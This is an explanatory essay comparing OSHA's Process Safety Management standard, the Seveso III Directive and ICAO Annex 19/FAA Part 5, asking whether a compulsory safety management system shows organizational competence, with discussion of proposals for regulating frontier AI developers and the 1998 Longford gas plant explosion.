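# Safety management system mandates as evidence of organizational competence

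## The three rules and what they require

A safety management system (SMS) is the documented set of roles, procedures and checks by which an organization finds hazards, controls them and verifies that the controls work. Airlines, refineries and chemical plants run such systems, and in much of the world the law requires them to write the system down, operate it and open it to a government inspector. Three prominent rules impose these duties. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the Process Safety Management standard (PSM) at sites that hold highly hazardous chemicals. The European Union's Seveso III Directive covers similar sites. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the requirement in Annex 19 to its founding convention, and national regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration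 (FAA) turn it into domestic law.

Outsiders rarely see how a firm handles danger from day to day. A compulsory safety management system (SMS) gives regulators, insurers and neighbours something to examine. Having one might show that the firm can manage serious risk, or only that it can produce the documents the law demands. The difference also matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a legislature could require the same of them.

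### What kind of rule this is

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the final rule that extended the American aviation requirement, gives a hypothetical example. A technician on an aircraft assembly line uses a tool without knowing that it is out of calibration. Once the aircraft is in service, an airline's pilots notice small, repeated flight-control problems and report them to their managers, who pass the hazard on to the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces the problem to the tool, corrects its calibration process, inspects its tools more often, works out which delivered aircraft the tool may have affected and sends maintenance instructions to their operators. This response requires a channel for reports, a person with the duty to assess them and a procedure that leads from the assessment to a repair, but no unusual insight. The FAA is promoting its own rule here, but the example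 gives a fair picture of the behaviour that lawmakers hope to compel.

A technical standard specifies features of the equipment itself, such as the wall thickness of a pressure vessel or the material of a pipe, which an inspector can check with instruments. An SMS rule mostly leaves such specifications to others. Under PSM, the employer must document that its equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* refers employers to the codes of bodies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Petroleum Institute. The management system determines who chooses the code, who checks that the vessel still meets it, and who decides what to do when it does not.

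A safety case, unlike an SMS, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation or product is safe enough for a particular use. A firm could run a good SMS without writing such an argument for any of its plants, or buy a persuasive safety case from consultants for a plant it manages badly. The two overlap in practice, since evidence about management usually forms part of the argument, and the Seveso regime combines them in one document for its most hazardous sites.

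Scholars of regulation call this approach management-based regulation. The lawmaker requires the firm to plan and manage its own risks but prescribes neither the technology nor the outcome. The approach is attractive because firms know their own operations best. The FAA gives this reason for its rule, describing the firms it covers as closest to the hazards. The approach also relies a good deal on the firm's own judgement, which is what an outsider wants to assess.

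### OSHA's Process Safety Management standard

PSM was mainly a response to two disasters. In December 1984, methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. In October 1989, an explosion at a Phillips chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. Congress called for a chemical process safety standard in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and OSHA issued PSM in 1992 as section 1910.119 of Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). The same amendments required the Environmental Protection Agency to set up a parallel scheme, the Risk Management Plan.

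*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, as published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), applies to a process that involves a listed chemical at or above a threshold weight. The threshold is 1,500 pounds for chlorine, 250 for methyl isocyanate and 100 for phosgene. The standard also applies to 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or of liquid with a low flashpoint, except for fuel that a workplace burns only for its own use and for some atmospheric storage tanks. Interconnected vessels count as a single process, and so do separate vessels close enough together that one release could involve them. The standard does not cover retail facilities, oil and gas well drilling and servicing, or normally unoccupied remote facilities.

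The OSHA rule applies regardless of a firm's size or record. A small employer can stop being covered by holding less of the chemical, and OSHA's guidance sensibly recommends considering this because a smaller inventory means a smaller possible disaster.

An employer inside the regime has fourteen elements to put in place:

1. Employee participation: the employer writes a plan for involving employees, consults them on the hazard analyses and gives them access to the results.
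2. Process safety information: before any hazard analysis, the employer compiles written data on the chemicals, the equipment and the technology of the process, including safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature and pressure.
3. Process hazard analysis: a team studies what could go wrong, which safeguards apply and what would follow if they failed, and a team revalidates the study at least every five years.
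4. Operating procedures: the employer writes instructions for every phase from first startup to emergency shutdown, and certifies each year that they are current and accurate.
5. Training: operators learn the process and its procedures before they work on it, and take a refresher at least every three years.
6. Contractors: the employer evaluates a contractor's safety record before choosing it and explains the hazards of the site, and the contractor trains its own workers.
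7. Pre-startup safety review: before hazardous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified process, the employer confirms that construction matches the design, that adequate procedures are in place and that operators have finished their training.
8. Mechanical integrity: the employer inspects, tests and maintains pressure vessels, piping, relief systems, emergency shutdown systems, controls and pumps.
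9. Hot work permit: the employer issues a permit for welding, cutting and similar work on or near the process, recording that the fire precautions are in place.
10. Management of change: the employer reviews and authorizes changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities before making them.
11. Incident investigation: within 48 hours the employer begins to investigate any event that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release.
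12. Emergency planning and response: the employer keeps an emergency action plan for the entire plant, with procedures for small releases as well.
13. Compliance audits: at least every three years the employer certifies that it has evaluated its own compliance, and it keeps the two most recent reports.
14. Trade secrets: the employer gives the people who do this work whatever information they need, secret or not, though it may ask them to sign confidentiality agreements.

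The third element, process hazard analysis, is a large part of what the rule requires. The employer may choose among several methods. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the design section by section and asks how each part could deviate from its intended operation. In a fault tree analysis, the team starts from an accident and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The team must have expertise in engineering and operations, and it must include at least one employee who knows the specific process and one member who knows the method. The analysis must cover earlier incidents with catastrophic potential, the siting of the facility and human factors. The employer must then resolve the team's recommendations, document how it did so and keep those records for the life of the process. OSHA phased in the requirement, giving employers until May 1994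 to finish a quarter of their initial analyses and until May 1997 to finish all of them.

The elements are meant to depend on one another, as an example from OSHA's guidance shows. Suppose a maintenance department wants to replace a steel valve with a brass one. If the new valve satisfies the design specification, it counts as a "replacement in kind" and the change procedure does not apply. If not, someone must set out the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and someone with authority must approve it. The employer then updates the process safety information and operating procedures where the change affects them, and informs and trains the affected workers before the equipment restarts. If the modification is large enough to alter the process safety information, the employer must also carry out a safety review before startup. If the first step is skipped, the drawings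 and instructions used in the next hazard analysis may no longer describe the plant.

The standard sets exact deadlines but only loose requirements for quality. Companies must revisit a hazard analysis every five years and start an incident investigation within 48 hours, but the analysis need only be "appropriate" to the complexity of the process, and procedures need only be "adequate". Such loose wording is probably unavoidable in a rule that covers everything from ammonia cold stores to refineries. OSHA concedes in its guidance that a hazard analysis depends on good judgement, and that a checklist can miss the most recent changes to a process. An outsider can therefore establish quite easily that an analysis took place on schedule, but will find it much harder to tell whether the team thought hard about the hazards.

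The fourteen elements also don't require a written safety policy, and they assign duties to "the employer" without naming an executive who is accountable for all of them. The European and aviation regimes both place requirements at higher levels of the organization.

### The Seveso III Directive

The European regime began with two accidents in the 1970s. In June 1974 a cloud of cyclohexane vapour exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. Two years later a plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns. European lawmakers adopted a first directive in 1982 and replaced it in 1996. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) replaced that second directive and has governed sites since June 2015. Each member state must write the directive's duties into national law and appoint a competent authority to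 inspect sites and enforce those duties.

Seveso III covers a wider range of harm than OSHA's PSM standard. PSM defines a catastrophic release by the danger to employees in the workplace. Seveso III defines a major accident as a major emission, fire or explosion that leads to serious danger to human health or the environment, inside or outside the site. The directive excludes military sites, hazards from ionising radiation, pipelines, transport between sites, most mining, and offshore oil and gas.

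Two thresholds for each dangerous substance divide the covered sites. A site at or above the first but below the second is a lower-tier establishment, and one at or above the second is upper-tier. A site with several substances, none of which reaches its threshold alone, must apply a summation rule. The operator divides the quantity *q* of each substance by its threshold *Q* and adds up the fractions:

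*q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1*

If the total reaches one, the site falls into that tier. A warehouse with half the upper-tier quantity of one toxic substance and six tenths of the upper-tier quantity of another has a total of 1.1, so it is upper-tier. Operators calculate the total separately for health, physical and environmental hazards.

Every covered operator must notify the authority of its substances and activities and must write a major-accident prevention policy. The policy sets out the operator's aims, the role and responsibility of management, and a commitment to keep improving the control of major hazards; the operator reviews it at least every five years. The SMS is the means of carrying the policy out. In Annex III the European Union treats it as a part of the firm's general management system, proportionate to the hazards and to the complexity of the organization, and lists seven issues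 for it to cover:

1. Organisation and personnel: roles and responsibilities at all levels, training, and the involvement of employees and subcontracted workers.
2. Identification and evaluation of major hazards: procedures for finding hazards in normal and abnormal operation and for assessing their likelihood and severity.
3. Operational control: instructions for safe operation, maintenance, alarms and temporary stoppages, and a strategy for ageing and corroding equipment.
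4. Management of change: procedures for planning modifications and for designing new installations.
5. Planning for emergencies: procedures for foreseeing emergencies and for preparing, testing and reviewing the plans.
6. Monitoring performance: continuous checks against the operator's own objectives, with a system for reporting and investigating major accidents and near misses.
7. Audit and review: periodic assessment of whether the system is effective and suitable, followed by a documented review and updating by senior management.

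Most of this has a counterpart in PSM, but the last two items go further. An American compliance audit has to verify that procedures are adequate and that people follow them, whereas a European operator must also assess whether the whole system is working and report the answer to its senior managers. The European list is much less specific, though. It has nothing like OSHA's list of equipment to inspect or OSHA's 48-hour limit for starting an investigation.

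The tiers differ most in what the operator must prove in writing. A lower-tier operator may carry out its policy by "other appropriate means, structures and management systems", so long as it takes the principles of Annex III into account. An upper-tier operator does not have this option and must also produce a safety report. The operator must show in the report that the policy and the SMS are in effect, that it has identified the major-accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures against them, that the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the installations are adequately safe and reliable, and that internal emergency plans exist. The report must also give the authorities enough information to plan emergency measures outside the site and to decide what others may build nearby. The operator must review the report at least every five years, after any major accident, and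 whenever new facts or technical knowledge justify it.

This is the closest thing in the three regimes to a safety case. The SMS is one part of the argument, and the rest comes from the hazards and engineering of the particular site. Operators of both lower-tier and upper-tier sites must also be able to prove to the authority, at any time, that they have taken all necessary measures.

### ICAO Annex 19 and the FAA's Part 5

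ICAO's provisions on safety management were scattered across several annexes to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, until its Council gathered them into Annex 19 in February 2013. The annex cannot bind an airline directly. States undertake to conform to its Standards, but only to try to conform to its Recommended Practices. A state that does not meet a Standard must notify ICAO of the difference under Article 38 of the convention. *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the letter in which ICAO sent the latest revision to governments, describes a Standard as binding on a state only to the extent that the state has not notified a difference. ICAO also admits in the letter that its governing bodies have repeatedly found these notifications late or out of date, so the record of differences is an imperfect guide to what each country requires.

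The central Standard obliges states to require an SMS from certain organizations under their authority. These include international commercial airlines and helicopter operators, the maintenance organizations that serve them, training organizations whose work exposes them to flight risks, air traffic services, certified aerodromes, and the designers and manufacturers of aircraft, engines and propellers.

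Amendment 2 has applied since 26 November 2026. The Council adopted it in June 2025, and ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025) lists it among the amendments that took effect that year. It adds certified heliports, operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, and the maintenance organizations that serve those operators. It also requires states to have a mechanism for periodically assessing each provider's SMS, which was previously only a recommendation, according to the slides in ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026). ICAO expected providers and states to need one to five years to adjust to the rewritten provisions, depending on the provision, so practice will probably lag behind the text for some time.

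The annex divides an SMS into four components, which contain twelve elements between them:

1. Safety policy, objectives and resources: management commitment, lines of accountability, the appointment of a safety manager, coordination of emergency planning, and documentation.
2. Safety risk management: identifying hazards, then assessing and controlling the risks that come from them.
3. Safety assurance: measuring safety performance and checking that the controls work, managing change, and continually improving the SMS.
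4. Safety promotion: training, and communication that explains to staff why the firm takes particular safety actions.

The first component fills the gap in PSM most directly. The organization must identify an "accountable executive" who answers for the SMS, regardless of their other duties, and signs the safety policy. It must also specify which levels of management may decide that a risk is tolerable. An outsider who reads a well-kept aviation SMS can see who accepted a given risk, at least on paper.

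In the United States, the four components appear almost unchanged in Part 5 of Title 14 of the CFR. *Part 5 Overview* (Eick, 2024), a set of FAA workshop slides, lists a subpart of general provisions, one subpart for each component, and a subpart on documentation and records. In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to require an SMS for scheduled airlines and other large carriers operating under Part 121 of the aviation rules. The FAA issued Part 5 in 2015, and by 2018 all of these carriers had a system that the agency found acceptable.

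Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes led to the SMS mandate for manufacturers. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. A review by the FAA, NASA and several foreign regulators recommended that the FAA encourage manufacturers to have a system safety function, such as an SMS, that is independent of the design organization. Congress went further and, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, directed the FAA to require an SMS from every company that holds both a type certificate, which approves an aircraft design, and a production certificate, which approves its manufacture.

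The FAA's 2024 rule carried out that order and added groups that Congress had not named. It covers charter and commuter operators (Part 135), commercial air tour operators, and companies that license a design to another manufacturer or build under such a licence. It excludes firms that only make parts, holders of approvals for modifications to someone else's design, and foreign companies whose designs the FAA has only validated. A covered firm's SMS has to cover only activities that directly affect aviation safety, so it can leave out payroll and customer payments.

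Trade associations objected to the breadth of the charter category, arguing that the FAA had designed Part 5 for large airlines. Several commenters thought it made little sense for a lone pilot to run a confidential reporting system. The FAA kept single-pilot operators in the rule but exempted some of them from requirements that depend on having a staff, such as employee reporting and designating management personnel.

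The rule also changed what an SMS must contain. The FAA's *Significant Changes to Part 5* (2024) lists a code of ethics stating that safety is the organization's highest priority, stronger protection for employees who report hazards, and a duty to notify other organizations of hazards they could address. Under that last duty, the airline in the FAA's example would report the flight-control problem to the manufacturer.

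American law defines a hazard more narrowly than the ICAO annex does. ICAO counts anything with the potential to cause or contribute to an accident or incident. The FAA considered that wording but kept its own definition, which covers only what could "foreseeably" do so. A firm with a Part 5 system has therefore promised to look for a slightly smaller set of dangers.

Existing charter and air tour operators have until 28 May 2027 to put an SMS in place and send the FAA a declaration of compliance. *The Safety Question Worth Asking Before Your Next Charter* (Business Jet Traveler, August 2026) reported that most operators had not yet said they would meet the mandate. For now, a charter company with an SMS may be one that chose to adopt it early. After the deadline, every lawful operator will have one, so customers will learn little from the fact that a company has an SMS.

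### The regimes compared

All three rules require a firm to identify hazards, train people, manage change, plan for emergencies and check its own work. They differ in how much detail they give about these tasks and in how far up the organization the duties reach.

| Regime | Hazard | Covered firm | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA Process Safety Management (29 CFR 1910.119) | Catastrophic release of toxic, reactive, flammable or explosive chemicals that endangers employees | Employer whose process holds a threshold quantity of a listed chemical or of flammable material | Fourteen elements, many with fixed intervals and detailed tasks |
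| Seveso III (Directive 2012/18/EU) | Major accident that endangers people or the environment, on or off the site | Operator of a lower-tier or upper-tier site, according to the quantity of dangerous substances | Prevention policy for all; an SMS on the seven issues of Annex III, with alternative arrangements open to lower-tier sites; a safety report for upper-tier sites |
| ICAO Annex 19 and FAA Part 5 (14 CFR Part 5) | Conditions or objects that could cause or contribute to an aircraft accident or incident | Under Annex 19, airlines, maintenance and training organizations, manufacturers, air traffic services, aerodromes and heliports; under Part 5, airlines, charter and air tour operators, and certain manufacturers | Safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion, with a named accountable executive |

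## The case for treating a safety management system as evidence of competence

Major accidents at chemical plants are too rare for an outsider to judge a plant well by its accident record. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year and a worse plant has a 1 in 100 chance. The better plant has about a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without a major accident and the worse plant has about a 90 per cent chance, so ten years without one is weak evidence that a plant is the better of the two.

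Supporters of safety management system (SMS) rules say outsiders should look at how a firm is managed. They argue that management failures underlie most major accidents, that a firm knows its own hazards better than any regulator could, and that a working system leaves records that an incompetent firm would struggle to produce.

### Management failure as a cause of accidents

The first European rules after Flixborough and Seveso concentrated on engineering. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) recounts that catastrophic accidents continued, and that industry and regulators then concluded that sound engineering was still necessary but deficient management was the root cause of most process accidents. The inquiry into the 1988 explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform,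 also emphasized management. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the inquiry's Cullen Report introduced the idea that an operator must "demonstrate" that it has a safety management system, and urged inspectors to give management as much attention as technical standards. The Seveso II Directive of 1996 imposed the same duty on operators.

Official guidance on that directive, Mitchison and Porter's *Guidelines on a Major Accident Prevention Policy and Safety Management System*, states that failures of the management system had contributed to over 85 per cent of the accidents reported to the Commission under the first directive. The preface gives this figure without counting the accidents, defining a management failure or saying who classified the causes. "Contributed" is also a weak verb, since a management failure can contribute to an accident alongside a corroded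 pipe and an operator's mistake. The directive's preamble makes a stronger causal claim about a smaller share, describing "the majority" of reported accidents as the result of managerial or organizational shortcomings.

The bigger problem is that the 85 per cent covers only plants that had accidents. Let *f* be the share of those plants with a management failure, and *p* the share of all plants with one. Bayes' rule then gives the accident risk at plants with such failures, relative to the risk at plants without them:

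*relative risk = f(1 − p) / p(1 − f)*

With *f* at 0.85, the risk ratio depends entirely on *p*. If half of all plants have management failures, those plants run nearly six times the risk of the others. If 85 per cent have them, both groups run the same risk, and an outsider learns nothing about accident risk by examining management. Mitchison and Porter give no value for *p*. Even a survey of plants that are running normally might not give a fair comparison, because investigators search much harder for management failures after an explosion than anyone does at such plants.

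The causal claim is therefore empirical, and it would fail if well-managed plants had major accidents as often as badly managed ones. The limited data available to Rosenthal and colleagues showed no clear fall in accidents after the new rules came in. They kept the theory and inferred that many firms, perhaps most, still lacked effective systems. They may well have been right. But this explanation can reconcile the theory with almost any accident data unless someone can tell in advance which systems are effective, and Rosenthal and colleagues conceded that neither the European nor the American requirements made that possible. They proposed to compare facilities that had reported accidents with facilities that had not, and to find out which answers to a management survey best predicted the group a facility belonged to.

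Their reply also weakens the case for treating a compulsory SMS as evidence of competence, because they defend the claim that management matters by accepting that many firms with a legal duty to manage well were not doing so.

### What firms know and regulators do not

The FAA argues that firms are closest to the hazards, which is a standard argument for management-based regulation. Coglianese and Nash write in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* that this approach treats a firm's internal management as the "vital ingredient" in solving regulatory problems. It makes the government a "meta-regulator", with the power to check whether firms regulate themselves adequately.

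*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out the conditions under which this makes sense. It divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and classifies rules by the stage at which the government intervenes. A technology standard prescribes equipment or methods, so it applies to the acting stage. A performance standard sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and leaves the method open. Management-based regulation applies to planning. The best choice depends on how much it costs the regulator to measure results and how similar the regulated firms are.

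| | Regulator can measure results cheaply | Regulator cannot measure results cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Technology or performance standard | Technology standard |
| Firms differ or their technology keeps changing | Performance standard | Management-based regulation |

Chemical safety belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. No laboratory test can establish that a plant handles its chemicals safely. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the PSM standard covered more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical factories to wastewater works. The people at each site know how a particular step tends to go wrong, where the equipment is weak and what has recently changed, all of which an inspector could easily miss.

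The theory supports a weaker conclusion than the one supporters of SMS rules draw from it. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation mainly where the alternatives are not feasible, which is a reason to pass the rule but doesn't show that a firm with a system is competent. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubted that the results would be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese and Lazer also assume, for the sake of analysis, that the firm knows more than its regulator. This is plausible for most chemical plants, but it could be false where a regulator sees hundreds of similar sites and a small operator sees only its own. Even where the assumption is true, the firm may still know too little to be safe.

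A firm that knows about a hazard may also have no reason to fix it, and Coglianese and Lazer model this problem in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost *C*. It then learns *M*, its net payoff from carrying out the plan, and decides whether to go ahead. *P₁* is the expected penalty for not planning, and *P₂* the expected penalty for planning without following through. Writing E(*M*) for the payoff that the firm expects before it plans, the two decisions come to this:

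- the firm plans if E(*M*) − *C* > −*P₁*
- the firm carries out the plan if *M* > −*P₂*

If a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a $1 million saving, and otherwise expects to find nothing of value, its expected benefit before planning costs, E(*M*), is $100,000. The firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If a regulator enforces only implementation, and there is a further 10 per cent chance that the analysis will reveal a hazard the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix, E(*M*) falls to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not planning. Coglianese and Lazer think that in most cases the government will have to enforce both planning and implementation.

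There are exceptions. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to follow the plan. About 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many of the projects saved money.

A careful plan is a fair sign of careful operation when safety pays for itself. Otherwise, the plan predicts what the firm will do only to the extent that penalties make the firm follow it.

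### Records as evidence

The argument from records is based on what a working system does every day. Mitchison and Porter describe a "management loop" in which a firm sets an objective, plans the work, does it, checks the outcome against the plan and corrects what went wrong. Each pass through the loop should produce records, for example of inspections, proposed changes, incident investigations and corrective actions.

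A competent plant that made the valve replacement in OSHA's example should have a dated request, an engineer's assessment, an approval, a revised drawing and a training list, all from before the restart. Several people in different departments produce these records for their own purposes. One person can forge a policy statement in an afternoon, but forging several years of records that agree with each other, with the maintenance invoices and with operators' memories would take a conspiracy, and might take more effort than doing the work. Coglianese and Lazer make the related point that a regulator can at least see signs of effort, such as whether a firm has hired people with the right training and studied the causes of its hazards.

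This argument depends on weak firms being unable to produce the same trail, which is again an empirical question. Coglianese and Lazer worried that weak firms could, pointing out that a firm's superior knowledge also lets it omit from its plan any hazard an inspector is unlikely to spot, particularly one that is expensive to fix.

The best evidence they report comes from food safety. In the late 1990s, American regulators began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify contamination hazards and the points where they could control them. In 2000 and 2001, the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 of these plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, including an incomplete hazard analysis at 42. This is strong evidence against the view that having a system proves competence. But it gives some support to the narrower claim that expert readers can find weaknesses in the documents,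 since these firms had evidently failed to fake a convincing analysis. Salmonella in the department's samples also fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, after the rule took effect, though the comparison does not control for other causes.

### The argument applied to AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*, which uses "guardrails" for fixed rules about design or results and "leashes" for management-based regulation. They consider AI too varied and too changeable for guardrails to be the main approach. Under a leash, a developer would have to document what each system is for and how it could fail or cause harm, and set risk procedures for its engineers to follow. The law could also require red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Regulators could inspect the paperwork and the training information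 behind it, and outside auditors could review the plan. For riskier systems, the plan might need the regulator's approval.

Coglianese and Crum give the example of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not classify her consistently. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. That is possible, but it can't be checked because no such review took place. As evidence that such rules work, they cite studies of pollution planning and food safety, where the harms are common enough for researchers to count. They also warn that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions".

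Frontier AI fits the theory less well than the chemical industry does. A handful of companies train broadly similar models, so differences between firms are a weak reason to avoid technology standards. The pace of change is a stronger reason, because Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as uniform only if its technology is also stable.

An earlier proposal gave management a smaller part. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, wanted regulators to set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of catastrophe and developers to prove that they stayed below it. Their illustrative limits included 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power, with no period over which to count either. Most of the proof would be technical, drawn from a model's behaviour, its internal workings and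 its training. But a developer would also have to show three things about its organization:

- that it could protect its models from theft
- that it had a sound safety culture
- that it could respond to a sudden emergency, including by alerting the government and withdrawing a model

For safety culture, Wasil and colleagues pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency's assessments of nuclear facilities, in which assessors watch operations, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions as well as documents. Such assessments are much stronger evidence than a written policy. The numerical limits are harder to defend because nobody had a method for showing that a risk of this kind was below 1 in 100,000.

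*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect such limits to things a developer can measure. The developer first states how much risk is tolerable, then sets pairs of thresholds. If a model reaches a given score on a test of dangerous capability, a given safeguard must reach a matching level of effectiveness, and development stops until it does. A named person owns each risk, the board oversees senior managers' decisions about risk, and an independent audit function can challenge those decisions. The paired thresholds would produce the kind of dated record that the argument for SMS rules relies on, because an auditor could compare when a model crossed a capability threshold with when the safeguard was ready. Campos and colleagues found that developers' published policies mostly lacked a defined risk tolerance or a systematic search for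 risks.

The claim about firms' knowledge is probably the weakest part of the argument for AI developers. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus in the field and judge that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management. They list unsolved problems at each stage from planning to mitigation, leaving out monitoring and record-keeping to keep the project manageable, but prescribe no organizational test for developers. A refinery's hazard team can draw on decades of experience with pumps and pressure vessels. A frontier developer surely knows more about its models than any government does, but its tests could fail to detect the danger even if it records them meticulously.

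## The case that a compulsory system shows little

Even weak firms can comply with a documentation law. Critics of the argument from records say that an outsider who learns that a refinery has an SMS knows hardly anything more than that the refinery has obeyed the law on this point.

### Signals and mandates

A credential helps to tell good firms from bad ones only if bad firms are less likely to hold it. That difference is plausible when certification is voluntary. A well-run firm already analyses its hazards and keeps records, so certification costs it little beyond the auditor's fee. A badly run firm would have to build those practices or fake them, and many will decide that the certificate isn't worth the trouble. The difference isn't guaranteed, since a firm with a poor record might certify to placate its insurer, but the decision to certify usually provides some information about the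 firm.

Under a mandate, a firm that would not have chosen to adopt a safety management system faces a penalty for having none, so it hires a consultant, adapts a template and files the result.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let *c* be the share of firms in an industry that are competent, *a* the share of competent firms that hold a credential, and *b* the share of weak firms that hold it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a firm with the credential is competent is:

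*P = ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)*

Suppose half of all firms are competent, and 60 per cent of competent firms and 20 per cent of weak firms certify voluntarily. A certificate then raises the probability that a firm is competent from 50 to 75 per cent. Now suppose the law requires every firm to produce safety management documents, and all competent firms and 95 per cent of weak firms do so. Having the documents raises the probability only to 51 per cent. If an inspector then visits, and 90 per cent of competent firms and 40 per cent of weak firms pass, a pass on its own raises the probability from 50 to 69 per cent.

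| Invented case | Competent firms that have it | Weak firms that have it | Probability of competence with it | Probability of competence without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certificate | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Compulsory documents | 100% | 95% | 51% | 0% |
| Passed inspection | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |

Under the mandate, a firm without documents is certainly weak, but only 2.5 per cent of firms lack them, and the regulator should already be dealing with those firms. For the other 97.5 per cent, having the documents is almost worthless as evidence of competence.

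With *c* fixed, the result depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so requiring better documents helps an outsider only if weak firms find the stricter standard harder to meet than competent firms do. Under a mandate, competent firms also lose a signal they used to have, as American charter companies will after their 2027 deadline.

The inspection restores much of the lost information in this example, but only because the inspector can tell good firms from bad. If the inspector merely confirmed that the documents existed, the outsider's estimate would stay at 51 per cent.

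### Where the required elements came from

In *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, a study for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Thomas (2012) found that these systems were developed with less rigour than the regulations imply. In the 1970s Britain's Robens Committee recommended that managers take responsibility for their own organizations' risks, and Parliament adopted the idea in 1974. As other regulators moved the same way, firms asked what they had to do to comply, and the regulators collected activities that looked like best practice. Thomas writes that a modern SMS "could be defined as an arbitrary collection of activities" that firms needed to meet their new duties.

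The lists of required elements vary a good deal. ICAO's annex has 12 elements and OSHA's standard has 14, while Australia's aviation regulator requires 15 and the country's rail regulations require 29. Thomas expects the lists to keep growing, because proposing to drop an element would take courage. Since firms limit what they spend on safety, each addition may draw effort away from the elements that matter most, and nobody has established which those are.

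Activities with a haphazard history can still work. Thomas concedes this with the old joke that nobody has run a randomized trial of the parachute. A firm that wants to stop an accident from recurring, for example, obviously has to find out what caused it. But the history weakens the system as evidence, because regulators did not choose the elements by finding out which ones distinguish safe firms from dangerous ones. A firm that has all of them has done several sensible things, but it is unknown how much those things help to tell safe firms from dangerous ones.

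In *SMS Under the Microscope*, a discussion of the review for the Flight Safety Foundation, Darby (2013) suggests that management commitment may be what improves safety. Committed managers would tend both to adopt an SMS and to run a safe operation, so the two would appear together even if the system contributed nothing. If so, a mandate compels the wrong thing, because a law can make executives sign a statement of commitment but can't make them committed. This is still a conjecture. Many of the studies that link commitment to safety rely on surveys in which the same people report on both, and Thomas warns that such studies cannot establish causation.

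### The Longford explosion

On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, in Victoria, Australia, killed two workers and injured eight. The fires burned for two days. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the accident affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about A$1.3 billion.

Esso Australia, a subsidiary of Exxon, had a safety management system that many in the industry judged to be world class, according to the Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers. The system, called the Operations Integrity Management System (OIMS), had eleven elements, including risk assessment, management of change, training and incident investigation. It consisted of about 140 manuals and documents, according to *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September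 1998* (Clarke, 2000).

The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* describes how the accident happened. In Gas Plant 1, the oldest of three on the site, circulating hot oil heated several vessels, including a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C. That morning the oil pumps stopped and the operators could not restart them. Cold liquid kept flowing, the exchanger cooled to about −48°C, and its steel became brittle. About four hours after the pumps stopped, staff restarted the flow of hot oil, hoping to fix a leak in a neighbouring exchanger. The sudden heat stressed the cold steel and a weld cracked. A cloud of vapour escaped, drifted about 170 metres to gas-fired heaters and caught fire.

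The operators and supervisors did not understand the danger. The judge who later sentenced Esso singled out a maintenance fitter who did, having learned about brittle steel in the navy. The fitter left just before the explosion. Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) notes that Exxon's specialists had long known about the hazard. The plant's operating procedures did not account for it.

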